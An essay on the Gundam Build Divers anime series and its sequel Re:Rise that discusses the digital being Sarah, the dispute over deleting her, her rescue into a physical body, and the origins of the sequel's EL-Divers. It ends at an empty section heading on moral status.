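# Sarah in Gundam Build Divers and the protection of emergent digital life

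## Who Sarah is and how she comes to threaten the game

Sarah is a character in *Gundam Build Divers*, a Japanese animated television series that TV Tokyo broadcast in 25 episodes from 3 April to 25 September 2018. Sunrise produced the series, Shinya Watada directed it, and Noboru Kimura oversaw the writing. Much of the story takes place inside an online game, and for nineteen episodes Sarah passes for a player, though an odd one. In episode 20, the game's administrators discover that no human is playing her. She is a digital being who came into existence inside the game without anyone designing her, and her growth is breaking it. The administrators decide to delete her, and the remaining episodes follow her friends' fight to get her out.

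Gundam is a science-fiction franchise that began in 1979, about giant robots and the people who pilot them, mostly in wartime. *Build Divers* is a spin-off without a war, set in the near future, about hobbyists who love Gundam as entertainment and build Gunpla, plastic model kits of the robots. Bandai makes these kits in real life, and the credits on GUNDAM.INFO, the franchise's official news site, list its hobby department as a partner in planning the series. That may help explain a premise on which Sarah's story depends, that the care somebody puts into a plastic model matters and has effects.

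### The game

Gunpla Battle Nexus Online, or GBN, is a virtual-reality game in which people pilot models they have built. A machine scans a player's finished kit, and GBN recreates it as a robot large enough to climb into. Players, called Divers, use avatars that need not look like them, or even like people. Rommel, one of the top-ranked Divers, appears as an ermine. Among such varied avatars, Sarah, a quiet girl with no human controlling her, does not stand out.

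A registered team of Divers is called a Force. Forces fight one another, but GBN also has collecting missions, festivals and places to visit, and in episode 16 the heroes set out to buy an island with their prize money. GUNDAM.INFO's story outline describes Divers as "inhabitants of GBN". This is literally true only of Sarah, since the other Divers log out and go home.

The head administrator is the Game Master, whose real name is Katsuragi. The game's developer goes by Ms. Tori. Security robots called Guard Frames police the game on instructions from the Game Master and his staff, according to the Gundam Wiki's *GBN-Guard Frame*.

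### A girl with no Gunpla

Riku Mikami is a fourteen-year-old admirer of GBN's champion, Kyoya Kujo. In episode 1, on his first day in the game, he answers a distress call and finds a girl unconscious. She has no memory of what happened to her. She encourages him through his first real fight and then disappears. She returns in episode 2, and Riku and his friend Yukio Hidaka learn that her name is Sarah and that she has no Gunpla registered, which is unusual in a game about piloting them. She rides in other people's cockpits instead, usually Riku's.

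Sarah does have a feeling for the models, which Sunrise's catalogue entry, *GUNDAM BUILD DIVERS*, calls an "amazing sensitivity to Gunpla". According to the Gundam Wiki's fan-written article *Sarah*, she can see at a glance how much love a builder has put into a model and what "feelings" the model has. Riku learns early that he should listen to her. In episode 2, his machine malfunctions when he switches on Trans-Am, a mode that briefly boosts its power, and Sarah begs him not to use it again. He uses it anyway in a duel with a much stronger Diver called Ogre, and the engines blow up. Sarah steps in, Ogre spares him, and Riku promises her that he will leave Trans-Am alone until he can control it. He keeps the promise in episode 9, when he has to fight Ogre's Force again.

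According to the wiki, which cites episodes 19 and 20, she can also sense where a person is in GBN and point to the place on a map, and she can raise a barrier to protect herself or her companions. Neither ability looks much like an ordinary player's skill, but GBN has enough special moves and hidden techniques that her friends have little reason to be suspicious.

They take her in, and in episode 5 Riku decides to start his own Force with Yukio, their classmate Momoka Yashiro, and Sarah. After Koichi Nanase, a veteran model builder, joins, Riku registers the Force as Build Divers in episode 7. In the same episode, he gives Sarah a pendant to thank her for saving him from Ogre. Ayame, a masked fighter, joins while they are preparing for their first Force battle. Momoka treats Sarah as a little sister and feeds her at lunch during the festival in episode 8. These scenes matter later because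 memories and attachments like these make Sarah's data grow.

### The Break Decal affair

By the time anyone suspects Sarah, GBN has already come close to ruin once. In episode 3, Kyoya tells Riku that he is investigating Mass-Divers, players who cheat with an illegal program called the Break Decal. It makes a Gunpla much stronger but also causes bugs, or malfunctions in the game world, and the damage grows over the following episodes. In episode 8, a Diver named Stea switches on a Break Decal at the festival and bugs break out around her. The festival returns to normal after Riku persuades her to switch it off. In episode 9, another user loses control of his Gunpla. By episode 10, Break Decals can make a damaged Gunpla regenerate, and Mass-Divers have used them to wipe out Rommel's Force, one of the strongest in the game.

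Tsukasa Shiba is responsible for the program. He used to play GP Duel, the game that GBN replaced, in which physical models fought each other and really broke. He thinks a battle isn't real unless the players' models are at risk, and he wants GBN gone. He wants the bugs that the Break Decal causes, and uses the extra strength it gives to attract players to it.

In episode 10, the Game Master tells Kyoya that the administrators can do nothing about the Mass-Divers for lack of evidence, so Kyoya gathers other players into the Coalition of Volunteers, an alliance of Forces, to find the culprit themselves. Sarah's instincts lead Riku towards Shiba's hiding place. According to GUNDAM.INFO's *Gundam Build Divers "Episode 12"* (2018), the two try to reason with Shiba while "a huge mobile armor", a war machine powered by the Break Decals, appears near the main battle. Critical failures spread across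 all of GBN. Riku and Sarah then power up his Gunpla together and turn the fight in their favor. According to Prime Video's *Gundam Build Divers*, episode 13 opens with the Divers holding a victory party after the Coalition has rid the game of Break Decals.

Within five episodes, the leading players have watched bugs go from spoiling a festival to causing failures across the whole game, so they already know that GBN can collapse. The administrators have also seen what happened when they waited for evidence. This is probably one reason they act so quickly in episode 20, when the evidence points to Sarah, who helped save the game eight episodes earlier.

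### What Ms. Tori found

Episode 20, "The Truth", starts out lighthearted. Koichi's sister Nanami has just joined the Force, and the friends play a silly mission together. Columnist Tom Aznable's *Deep Dive*, an inventory of the episode's references to older Gundam works, lists a robot cockroach, robot dinosaurs and a carp that Sarah has caught, among other things. But new bugs have been appearing in GBN, and the administration traces them to Sarah. *Deep Dive* also records that a Guard Frame bears down on her and Ms. Tori pushes it back, briefly taking the form of a crystal phoenix.

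Ms. Tori tells the Build Divers what she believes Sarah to be. The Gundam Wiki's summary of her explanation comes down to four steps:

1. When a Diver logs in, GBN recreates the Gunpla from the scan. It then transmits the Gunpla's data for missions and battles.
2. Both operations add a little data that should not be there. The excess is about one-millionth of the total, and nobody expected it.
3. The excess is the Diver's feelings for the Gunpla.
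4. The excess data from all the Divers combined, and Sarah was born from the combination.

A one-gigabyte model would bring about one kilobyte of excess data with it, roughly a paragraph of plain text. But a popular game has many players who log in day after day, so the excess adds up.

Only the first two steps describe events in the system that its developer can check. The third and fourth are her theory, though plot summaries tend to present it as fact that Sarah is made of players' feelings. The story does establish that she is a new kind of living being. The administration announces this officially, and GUNDAM.INFO's *Gundam Build Divers "Episode 21"* (2018) gives its term for her, "EL-Diver", short for Electronic Life Diver. But the size of the excess doesn't show what she is made of, since the unexplained data could be feelings or noise from the scanner.

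There is something to be said for the theory all the same. Ms. Tori built GBN and is better placed than anyone to know what its data ought to contain. The theory also makes sense of Sarah's oddest trait, since a being who formed out of builders' feelings might well recognise such feelings in a model at a glance. It may even account for her blank memory in episode 1, if she had hardly any past to remember. The weak point is the fourth step. Countless scraps of feeling from people who have never met do not obviously add up to one girl with a character and a point of view of her own, and the explanation, at least as the wiki reports it, has no mechanism for that. Nor does it give a reason why the process should have happened only once. (It had not, as the sequel *Build Divers Re:Rise* later reveals.)

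If Ms. Tori is right, every Diver who ever cared about a model had a small part in making Sarah, including those who will soon pursue her.

### Why her growth does harm

Sarah causes bugs in GBN because she keeps growing. As she lives in the game, she gains memories and feels things she has not felt before, and in a digital being all of this is data. GBN has to hold that data, so her growth puts more strain on the system and the bugs become more frequent. The one-millionth from which she originated was also data that GBN was never meant to hold, but it is not the source of the bugs.

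According to the Gundam Wiki, the system still has some room to tolerate this at the time of episode 20, but that will not last. Her bugs will eventually surpass those of the Break Decals, and the administrators believe GBN could collapse within months.

Sarah can overload GBN, which handles crowds of players without difficulty, probably because her entire mind is in the system and grows every day. For the players, GBN stores only avatars and robots, while their memories and emotions stay in their own heads. This explanation is an inference from the premise, and no character states it.

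GUNDAM.INFO's official synopsis for episode 21 reports the administration's announcement that Sarah's "existence" is causing the outbreaks, whereas the fuller account blames her growth. If growth is the cause, the administrators could conceivably stop it and let her stay, rather than having to remove her to make GBN safe. That would be a poor rescue, however, since growing, for Sarah, means having experiences and coming to care about things, and nothing further could happen to her if her growth were stopped.

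Sarah does not intend to cause the bugs. Shiba wanted to destroy GBN, the Mass-Divers chose to cheat, and Stea could end the damage at the festival by switching off her Break Decal. Sarah did not choose to come into existence, and she cannot hold the bugs back by trying harder or behaving better. If anything, her good behaviour is part of the problem, since the pendant, the lunches with Momoka and the afternoon with the carp must all, on this account, have added to the load.

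The danger the administrators describe is real. By episode 25, according to GUNDAM.INFO's *Gundam Build Divers "Episode 25"* (2018), bugs have driven the Raid Boss, a giant enemy that many players fight together, out of control, and a mutation is eating into the main system and threatening GBN with "imminent collapse". This shows that bugs can bring the whole game down, but it does not prove that the estimate of months was correct, because the attempt to rescue Sarah is by then under way and other things have changed.

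Outside GBN, hardly anyone seems to notice. Reviewing the sequel, *Gundam Build Divers Re:RISE*, for Anime News Network, Lauren Orsini wrote that one of her "big gripes" with the 2018 series was that a game had spontaneously created a digital lifeform and the world beyond the game treated it as no big deal. The complaint is fair, since no government or court takes up Sarah's case and no scientist asks to meet her. The game's maintainers and players decide what to do with her.

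## The dispute over deleting Sarah and how it ends

The Game Master decides to delete Sarah in episode 20, soon after he learns what she is. The administration cannot remove the bugs while she stays in the system, so, according to the Gundam Wiki, he turns to an update patch that will erase her along with them. The administrators think GBN could last for months, but Sarah has only until the next update.

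In episode 21, after the administration names Sarah as the cause of the bugs, players all over GBN search for her. The Build Divers also search for her, because she has run away from them too.

Players join the hunt even though the staff could leave it to their Guard Frames, which may seem odd. TV Tropes' *YMMV / Gundam Build Divers*, a fan-written page about audience reactions, attributes similar complaints to a cultural difference, in that players of many Japanese online games largely police themselves while Western players expect a moderator to step in. GBN's players have also policed the game successfully before, when Kyoya's Coalition of Volunteers got rid of the Break Decals after the administrators could not. Kyoya now leads a second Coalition, which takes the administration's side against Sarah's friends.

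### The case for deletion

The Game Master, Kyoya and Rommel all want GBN to survive and accept that Sarah must be deleted, but for quite different reasons.

The Game Master treats Sarah as a maintenance problem. He sees her as a digital entity comparable to a bug, and the wiki describes him as having no qualms about erasing her. He and his staff also prefer to call her "EL-Diver" instead of using her name. If they want to distance themselves from her, the term is a strange choice, because it stands for Electronic Life Diver and so describes her as both alive and a player. Still, part of his case doesn't depend on his low opinion of her. He is responsible for a game that many people use, he has found out what is breaking it, and in episode 20 he knows of only one way to stop the damage.

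Kyoya doesn't seem to think of Sarah as a bug. He has known her since episode 3, when he put his own Gunpla between her and an enemy's beam cannon. In episode 22, he asks her what she wants, which would be pointless if she were just a software fault. But he has spent the whole series protecting GBN, and he puts its survival first. When the Build Divers bring him a plan to get Sarah out, he and the rest of the Coalition refuse to cooperate because it will probably fail and could bring down GBN.

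He is harsh about it in public. In Prime Video's synopsis of episode 22, he "seems like a different person from his previous self", and in episode 24, according to GUNDAM.INFO's *Gundam Build Divers "Episode 24"* (2018), he addresses Riku coldly as just another Diver. In private, he comes close to tears after talking to Sarah. He is probably putting on the coldness to go through with a decision he hates.

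According to TV Tropes, Rommel sides with the administration because people who cannot walk or talk in the physical world can do both in GBN. Most Divers could find another hobby if the game collapsed, but someone who can walk only in GBN would lose far more, despite having done nothing to cause the crisis. This is a good reason not to treat GBN as just a toy when weighing it against Sarah's life.

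Each of the three men would need a different reason to change his mind. The Game Master would find it hard to stay indifferent to Sarah if he came to see her as somebody. Kyoya seems to see her that way already but objects to the danger of the rescue, so he would need a safer plan. Rommel worries about what GBN gives to people, and that concern would disappear if Sarah could leave without harming the game. He and Kyoya can both hold their positions without believing that she is worth less than a human being.

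According to TV Tropes, the series clearly presents the administrators as being in the wrong, but plenty of fans regard the deletion as a grim necessity because Sarah would die anyway if GBN were destroyed. That is a strong reason not to leave her in GBN, but a much weaker reason to reject a rescue, which is meant to get her out.

### The case for rescue

Riku and his friends regard Sarah as a person. They have travelled with her, eaten with her and relied on her judgement for most of the series, and learning that no human is playing her doesn't change that. If she is a person, the administration is proposing to kill their friend, who has done nothing wrong.

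Riku and his friends refuse to choose between Sarah and GBN. They could hardly dismiss GBN as only a game, since they all became friends there and Riku and Sarah risked a great deal to save it in episode 12. At first, saving both is little more than a hope, and they will lose both if nobody can separate Sarah from the bugs. It becomes a real option in episode 21, when Koichi thinks of a way to get her out.

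During the search for Sarah, Riku is attacked by Ogre, the powerful Diver who spared him in episode 2. Ogre wants a showdown and accuses Riku of having risen so fast by relying on Sarah's power. If that were true, Riku would have a selfish reason for wanting her back. By the end of the fight, Ogre accepts that Riku's strength is his own. TV Tropes points out that Sarah's power had come into play only against Break Decals, which no longer exist in GBN. Riku keeps looking for her even though he can win battles without her.

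Two of the best-known Divers also join the rescuers. One of them, Tigerwolf, is a martial artist with a wolf avatar who trained Riku and Yukio in episode 4 and taught them, among other things, to tell the virtual world from the real one. When he hears that Sarah is an electronic lifeform, news that turns most of GBN against her, he becomes a freelance Diver and joins the Build Divers. He evidently doesn't think being virtual makes her unreal in any way that matters.

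Shahryar, one of GBN's top two builders, begins the battle in episode 23 on the Coalition's side. He fights his old rival Tigerwolf, and once they have settled which of them is stronger, they agree to help the Build Divers. Characters in this series often change their minds during a fight, as Ogre has just done, but Shahryar may also have a reason of his own. He judges a model by the love that has gone into it. If Ms. Tori is right about where Sarah came from, Sarah is made of that same love, so he would find it especially hard to call her a fault in the system.

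### What Sarah wants

The clearest sign that Sarah wants to stay with her friends comes in episode 12, before anyone threatens her. At the worst moment of the fight against the Break Decals, she admits how she feels about being with everyone, and Riku's Gunpla grows wings of energy in response. According to TV Tropes, some viewers found this an awkward way to win a battle.

In episode 21, Sarah leaves her friends. TV Tropes describes her as knowing what she is and fearing that others will find her weird, and she has now learned that she is also endangering the game. She could have asked her friends to hide her, but she runs from them along with everyone else. This spares them a fight with the rest of GBN, whether or not that is her reason.

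When they next see her, in episode 22, she is standing beside Kyoya in a special broadcast to all Divers. They are shocked, and Riku tries to contact Kyoya to find out what she really intends. Kyoya goes to the room where she is confined and asks her what she wants. Her choice shocks him, and he walks out without speaking, nearly crying. Most likely she has told him that she is willing to be deleted so that GBN can survive, since a plea to live would hardly have surprised him. That would also explain why she stands beside him in the broadcast.

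In episode 24, as Riku gets close, Sarah runs towards him, crying out. She seems to want what she wanted in episode 12. This need not contradict what she told Kyoya, since somebody can be willing to die for a place and still want to live. If the transfer works, she can have both things she cares about. But it carries a risk to GBN, and her running to Riku doesn't show whether she has accepted that risk or is simply frightened and glad to see him.

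### The Build Decal

Koichi's plan is to take Sarah out of GBN, so that she can go on growing somewhere else. The game would no longer have to hold her memories and feelings, and the administrators would have no reason to erase her. It has several parts:

1. Koichi asks Tsukasa Shiba for help. The two were teammates in the days of GP Duel, and Tsukasa is the man behind the Break Decal.
2. They adapt the Break Decal into the Build Decal, a program meant to move Sarah's data out of GBN without breaking the game.
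3. They need somewhere to put her, so they use a specially built Gunpla, the Mobile Doll. PLA-NET Coating, a technology left over from GP Duel, will allow her to move it in the physical world.
4. The Build Divers have to get Sarah back from the Coalition before the administration installs its patch.
5. They then use the Build Decal to transfer her data into the Mobile Doll.

Koichi's plan is somewhat ironic in what it uses. He wants to save Sarah, who lives in GBN, with a version of the program that was meant to destroy GBN, and to give her a body that works because of GP Duel.

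In episode 22, the transfer has a low chance of success. A reviewer for the entertainment site Monkeys Fighting Robots adds that a failed attempt would produce feedback that could destroy the entire network. The reviewer noted that this is more or less what Tsukasa originally wanted, and thought there was a good chance he would betray the others. He doesn't, but the suspicion is reasonable. Kyoya, who spent months of the story's first half chasing the Break Decals, is supposed to risk GBN on a new version of the same program, with Tsukasa again involved in making it.

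If no one acts, the bugs will eventually destroy GBN, and Sarah with it. The patch would save GBN but kill Sarah. A successful transfer would save both, but a failed one could destroy both, perhaps sooner than the bugs would. The Build Divers are therefore asking every other player to accept a danger that the patch would spare them, and Kyoya's side is asking the Build Divers to give up their friend while she still has a chance.

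As a compromise, the administrators could have delayed the patch for a while. If GBN really had months left, Koichi and Tsukasa could have spent some of that time making the Build Decal safer. But the collapse in episode 25 suggests that waiting would have been more dangerous than it looked.

### The battle for Sarah

Neither side can persuade the other, so the Build Divers propose a Force battle to get Sarah back. According to GUNDAM.INFO (2018), the Coalition accepts "in order to protect the GBN world". The Build Divers can attempt the transfer if they win, but the deletion goes ahead if they lose.

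This is an odd way to make the decision, because skill at piloting robots has no bearing on whether the Build Decal will work. But Forces are used to settling disputes this way. In episode 16, the Build Divers fought another Force over an island they both wanted to buy. Kyoya also has reason to expect a win, since he is the champion and his side has far more players. A victory would end the rescue publicly, whereas a refusal might have led the Build Divers to try it behind his back.

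In episode 23, Riku and Momoka try to slip past the Coalition's defences and reach Sarah while the others keep its forces busy. Tigerwolf and Shahryar form a new alliance, but Kyoya soon defeats them both easily and then challenges Riku to a duel.

Riku hesitates at the start of the battle because, according to GUNDAM.INFO's synopsis of episode 24, he remembers a promise he once made to Kyoya, his longtime hero and now his opponent. The Build Divers are close to losing when Ogre arrives with his Force. Ogre had stayed out of the first Coalition after his brother Do-ji used a Break Decal, and his great ambition is to beat Kyoya. He and Riku fight the champion together, and Riku gets past him.

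Riku's Gunpla is badly damaged by then, and it breaks up into falling light as Sarah runs to meet him. He ejects and catches her. According to TV Tropes' *The character list for Gundam Build Divers Re:RISE*, viewers learn only in the sequel that a Coalition sniper could have shot him down on the way but decided not to, for reasons involving another EL-Diver.

The Game Master, who had ordered Sarah's deletion, awards the victory to the Build Divers and lets her friends try to save her. He may have come to see her differently, or he may only be keeping to the terms of the battle.

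### The collapse and the transfer

In episode 25, the Build Divers are about to begin the transfer when the system starts to fail. GBN had been preparing for a Raid Battle, but the Raid Boss is now out of control and appears in several places at once, including a city on the moon, according to Aznable. According to GUNDAM.INFO, the mutation that threatens the main system is at the lobby tower of the Far East base.

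Riku and his teammates attack first, and then all the Divers join them. The Coalition fights alongside the people it had just been trying to stop, and the administrators join in too. An upgraded Guard Frame called the GBN-Base Gundam appears for less than a minute, which disappointed fans who had expected it to do more.

Both sides can help protect GBN without giving up their arguments. Kyoya and Rommel joined the Coalition to protect it. The Build Divers wanted to save it all along, and they also need it to stay online long enough to get Sarah out.

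The collapse gives each side some evidence. Sarah's friends have prevented the patch, so she is still in GBN when the bugs nearly destroy it, as the Game Master had warned. But the disaster Kyoya feared from the rescue itself does not happen. The system fails before the transfer, and after the players beat the boss, the Build Decal moves Sarah's data out of GBN and she wakes up in the Mobile Doll.

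### Sarah's new life

Sarah can now move around in the physical world in a body the size of a model kit, called HER-SELF Mobile Doll Sarah. The body is also her own Gunpla. For most of the series she didn't have one and had to ride in other people's cockpits.

According to the wiki, Sarah can still log in to GBN from the Mobile Doll, and she looks the same there as she did before. She can also pilot a robot version of the Mobile Doll inside the game, so she no longer needs a seat in Riku's machine.

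Many of the other friends meet in the real world for the first time. Tigerwolf turns out to look like a fitness trainer and Shahryar to be a wealthy foreigner, and the group finishes the day with karaoke. Tsukasa helped to save Sarah, but he is still avoiding Kyoya and several of the others because of what he did with the Break Decals.

Sarah's position has changed more than anyone's, because she used to live in GBN and now visits it as her friends do, logging out and going home afterwards.

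## How Build Divers Re:Rise continues the story

Sunrise Beyond, a studio founded in 2019, made the sequel, *Gundam Build Divers Re:Rise*. Shinya Watada returned as director. Yasuyuki Muto was the writer, although the Gundam Wiki credits Noboru Kimura, who oversaw the writing of the first series. The 26 episodes came out online between 10 October 2019 and 27 August 2020. The pandemic delayed production for two months just before episode 19, in which viewers learn what happened to a girl called Eve.

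The story begins two years after the second Coalition's battle. Hiroto Kuga, a seventeen-year-old who used to belong to Kyoya's Force, Avalon, drifts through GBN alone, doing jobs for other players and looking for Eve. In episode 1, he and three strangers answer a call for help from Freddie, a boy who looks like a dog. Freddie had meant to reach Riku's team. The game registers the four as a Force called "BUILD DIVERS", and one of them, May, changes a letter because the name is taken.

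The four think Freddie's world, Eldora, is a new story mission. In episodes 12 and 13, they realise that it is a real planet thirty light years away. The villagers they have been defending are living people, and the inhabitants of a city they failed to protect really died.

### Eve and Hiroto

Episode 19 goes back several years, to when GBN was replacing GP Duel. Hiroto is trying out a Gunpla of his own design, the Core Gundam, when it malfunctions and forces him to land. There he meets Eve. She shows him around the game's landscapes to give him ideas for his models, and over the next few years they clear missions and enter tournaments together. He joins Avalon at her suggestion, gives her an earring and falls in love with her. In episode 3, he remembers her telling him that GBN is worth protecting even though its world is artificial.

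Eve is the first EL-Diver, and for most of this time she keeps that from him. She considers Sarah her little sister, though Sarah does not know she has a sister. Eve's existence causes only small bugs, but Sarah's causes much worse ones, which Eve has been absorbing into herself.

By episode 20, the first Coalition has beaten the Break Decals, but the damage they did has left Eve unable to hold any more bugs. If the ones inside her escape, they will destroy GBN. She tells Hiroto what she is and asks him to erase her along with the bugs. He pleads with her, then gives in and lets his Core Gundam fire the fatal shot by remote control, with the help of her EL-Diver power. As she fades, she asks him to keep helping others, and to help other EL-Divers, above all Sarah.

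The next day, Avalon captures Sarah. Hiroto fights for the second Coalition as a sniper, and he has Riku in his sights as Riku's battered Gunpla heads for Sarah. According to TV Tropes, he nearly shoots out of spite. Then he remembers his promise and fires into the ground.

Eve had wanted to save both GBN and Sarah, but Hiroto could not be sure of saving both. The administrators would delete Sarah, the sister Eve had asked him to protect, if he shot Riku, but letting Riku through meant the transfer might destroy the game Eve had just died for. He kept his promise, left Avalon, and spent two years believing he was not fit to help anyone.

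Sarah's rescue in the first series seemed to require little sacrifice, but Re:Rise reveals that another EL-Diver, Eve, had died a few days earlier to keep GBN running. Koichi thinks of moving Sarah out of the game in episode 21, and Eve dies the day before Sarah's capture becomes public in episode 22, so he must have been working on a way to save an EL-Diver at about the time Hiroto was erasing Eve. It is unknown whether the Build Decal could have moved Eve with so many bugs inside her.

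Eve's secret work may also explain two oddities in the first series, though no character makes the connection. Sarah had been growing since episode 1, yet the administrators traced no bugs to her until episode 20, which makes sense if Eve had been absorbing them. GBN also nearly collapsed in episode 25, well before the administrators expected, when nobody was absorbing Sarah's bugs any longer.

Re:Rise added all of this retroactively. TV Tropes points out that Hiroto was supposedly at Avalon's base in episodes 22 to 24 of the first series, but those episodes show no sign of him. Riku and his friends also knew nothing about Eve, so her death doesn't affect whether they decided well with what they knew.

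Hiroto still resents them, understandably, because he had accepted that an EL-Diver must die for GBN, while they refused to accept it and got their friend back. He starts to recover in episode 20, when he tells his new teammates the whole story. May hugs him, tells him to cry as much as he likes, and reminds him that Sarah and the other EL-Divers could flourish because he chose to hold back another shot. He had apparently never considered this in the two years he spent thinking about the shot he fired.

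In episode 24, May tells Riku's team about Eve and arranges for Hiroto to meet Riku and Sarah privately. Kyoya brings photographs and records of Eve that he had secretly kept because he could not bring himself to delete them. Riku apologises desperately. Hiroto replies that he holds no grudge, that Eve wanted Sarah to live, and that they helped him keep his promise. According to the Gundam Wiki, Sarah realises that Eve must have sensed her and taken on the bugs to prolong her life. She cannot thank Eve, but she and Riku welcome Hiroto as one of the Build Divers.

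### Eighty-seven EL-Divers

By the time of the sequel, players and administrators know of 87 EL-Divers. The last is a boy in the spin-off manga *Gundam Build Diver Rize*, who appears in front of a player called Tetsu and takes his name from the first word that comes into his head.

The administrators have released a new version of GBN to prevent another crisis like Sarah's. According to Gundam.info, the upgrade also gives players sensory feedback to make play more realistic. Nobody explains how the system copes with 87 growing minds when one nearly destroyed it. Probably the update helps, and so do the bodies, if an EL-Diver who has one no longer needs GBN to hold all of her memories.

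Koichi and Tsukasa provide the technology for these bodies. Tsukasa, who once wanted GBN gone, now helps people born in it live outside it. Most of the EL-Divers in the sequel have Mobile Dolls that resemble them, but Rize's body is a copy of Hiroto's Core Gundam, which Rize had seen in the game and liked. Tetsu built it to his instructions.

EL-Divers also need someone to explain the world to them. TV Tropes describes the well-known Divers of the first series as surrogate parents to the newcomers. Koichi seems to have looked after Sarah, and Tetsu becomes a father to Rize. Magee, a flamboyant veteran player who runs a bar, takes charge of May, who calls him "Mama". These arrangements are generous but private, and they depend on enough kind hobbyists being available.

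### May's two lives

May looks like she is in her late teens but is two years old at most. According to the Gundam Wiki, which cites the manual for her model kit, she arose from surplus data based on passion for Gunpla battles. That origin shaped her character, and she spends her days fighting. Her machine, the WoDom Pod, has an enormous head and long, sharp legs. In episode 9, an enemy wrecks it and her Mobile Doll emerges, which reveals what she is.

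May is the second-best fighter on the team inside GBN and can kick an object several times her size across a field, but in the real world she is the size of a model kit. When she gathers her teammates in person in episode 13, Nanami comes along as her bodyguard and carries her. May, who rarely shows emotion, gets flustered, flails her arms and shouts "Taxi!" The scene is played for laughs, but May does depend on Nanami to get around. Seeing how an EL-Diver lives in the real world helps persuade Hiroto to stop clinging to false hope about Eve.

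At the end of episode 12, server failures around the world force everyone out of GBN. Human players wake up at home. Before the Build Decal, an EL-Diver would have had nowhere to go, but May can wait out the shutdown in the small body of her Mobile Doll, where she can also hold a meeting.

With Magee's help, May takes on the task of finding Masaki Shido, a player who disappeared without logging out, because an EL-Diver can search GBN's vast dimensions for traces of him. She is less sure of herself with feelings, and believes she has a narrower range of them than other EL-Divers, though TV Tropes interprets this as inexperience. In episode 20, she kisses Hiroto on the cheek, which embarrasses the other two, and explains that her guardian told her to do this when somebody is sad. In the last episode, she cries when Hiroto thanks her for having been born, and is puzzled because she thought people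 cried only from sadness.

Also in the last episode, Hiroto notices that the pendant on May's armband is the earring he gave to Eve. May has had it since she came into existence, without knowing what it meant, and he concludes that some of Eve's lost data went into making May.

In episode 10, Hiroto had asked May whether an EL-Diver who disappears is gone for good. The earring is at best a partial answer. TV Tropes suggests that May could be Eve reborn, or something like a daughter of Eve and Hiroto, while the Gundam Wiki says only that Eve's data may have been used. The daughter comparison seems better, because May treats Hiroto as a stranger when they meet and has her own personality. Something of Eve has carried on in May, but Eve herself does not seem to have come back.

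### An older source for EL-Divers

In the first series, Ms. Tori traced Sarah's origin to tiny amounts of excess data, which she believed were players' feelings for their Gunpla. The sequel adds a second, much more distant source.

Episode 17 recounts the history of the Ancients, a people who once lived on Eldora and fought a war that devastated it. Most of them left to look for another home. A small group stayed and turned themselves into data, intending to return when the planet had recovered. They had a material called Shining Sand that could build bodies for them, and the same material builds bodies and Gunpla for Hiroto's team whenever Freddie summons them. Those who stayed died in the conversion, but a small piece of their data survived for ages, proved compatible with GBN, and made its way there.

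Eve hints at the same thing in episode 20 when, according to TV Tropes, she speaks of a "guidance from the stars" behind her kind. In episode 26, Ms. Tori meets Kyoya and the Game Master in the real world and connects some trouble GBN had during its development to Alus, a machine the Ancients built, because the trouble resembles Alus's energy signature. She suggests that the Ancients' data was entering the system at that time and could have been the final trigger that made EL-Divers possible.

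This supplements the excess-data account. A trigger needs something to act on, and players' feelings still shape the result, since May's love of fighting comes from the players whose surplus data went into her. The new account also helps explain the weakest step in the old one, how strangers' feelings combined into one girl. If part of a mind was already in the system, the feelings could have gathered around it. That would also fit Eve's early arrival, since she met Hiroto not long after GBN opened, when players had had much less time to leave feelings behind.

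EL-Divers are more likely a new kind of being to which the Ancients contributed something than the Ancients reborn. Two of the Ancients look almost exactly like Eve and Sarah and have the same voice actors, which players' feelings alone can hardly explain. But neither Eve nor Sarah remembers a life on Eldora, and if EL-Divers were the Ancients reborn, a single surviving fragment would have to account for dozens of different people. The Ancients certainly did not plan to create EL-Divers, since they were trying to get home.

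Ms. Tori's second theory is about as tentative as her first. It rests on a similarity between two signals, and nobody tests it.

### Masaki asks to die

Masaki, the missing player, has been in a coma for six months. Cuadorn, a giant winged beast who guards Eldora, accidentally brought him there while trying to reach the Ancients. Masaki chose to stay and fight for the inhabitants, but Alus captured him, took control of his mind, and made him attack them.

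By episode 22, the control over Masaki is slipping and his body on Earth is failing. He begs Hiroto to kill him because he cannot bear what he has done. Cuadorn, who blames himself for Masaki's capture, is ready to do it out of mercy, but Hiroto and May stop him. According to TV Tropes, Hiroto argues that Masaki would lose any chance to make amends and that Cuadorn would have to live with the guilt, which Hiroto understands better than anyone else there. Hiroto then tears off the corrupted parts of Masaki's Gunpla, which turn out to be controlling him, and Masaki wakes up in hospital.

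This is close to what Eve asked for, and this time Hiroto refuses. The cases differ in important ways, though. Masaki's trouble came from a machine attached to his Gunpla, and Hiroto could remove it. The bugs were inside Eve, she had run out of room for them, and Hiroto knew of no way to remove them. Masaki also asked in despair, after months under someone else's control, while Eve had a definite disaster to prevent and seems to have thought it through. Saving Masaki shows that Hiroto has learned to look for another way before he agrees, but not that he could have saved Eve.

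### Alus

The Ancients built Alus, an artificial intelligence, to protect Eldora from invaders. He was damaged in their war and slept for ages, during which Freddie's people evolved. When he woke, he took them for invaders and set out to exterminate them. In episode 11, according to Anime News Network, he asks Hiroto's team why they are with "that thing", meaning Freddie. In the next episode, he destroys the city of Seguri from orbit, killing Freddie's brother and most of the Resistance. When anyone questions him, he repeats that his duty is to protect the planet.

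In episode 23, May argues that the team should stop Alus without destroying him, because he is only following his programming and doesn't know any better. Muran, a Resistance fighter who has lost many comrades, has reservations, but the team agrees to try.

May has a good case. Unlike Sarah, Alus means to kill the people he attacks, but he is badly mistaken about who they are, and the damage to his mind is not his fault. In episode 25, Freddie points out, although he is a survivor, that his people could not have existed without Alus, who spent ages repairing and protecting the planet. For a moment, Alus seems to understand that they are the natives. But he cannot abandon his orders, and when Masaki warns him that the "people of the Gunpla" will always be there to stop him, he decides that GBN's players are the real invaders and uploads himself and his fleet into the game.

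A third Coalition is waiting for Alus, and this time the Build Divers and the administrators are on the same side from the start. Masaki and Cuadorn destroy his mainframe on Eldora so he cannot retreat. In episode 26, Hiroto and Riku delete him. In his last moments, he sees two of the Ancients, the friends he had been waiting for.

The players could stop Alus from wrecking GBN without contradicting May's argument, and he had refused a chance to stand down. Still, she had hoped to stop him without killing him, and nobody appears to have looked for a way to do that once he was cut off inside the game. Sarah's friends had spent days working out how to get her out, while Alus's only surviving friend from the old days, Cuadorn, was blowing up Alus's mainframe.

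Afterwards, Hiroto's team visits the field of flowers where Sarah woke up in the first episode of the first series. They find a baby with purple eyes and a pendant shaped like one of Alus's machines, and May takes him in. He is the 88th EL-Diver, formed from what remained of Alus's data and his wish to protect Eldora.

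## Whether Sarah has moral status and whether deletion could be justified

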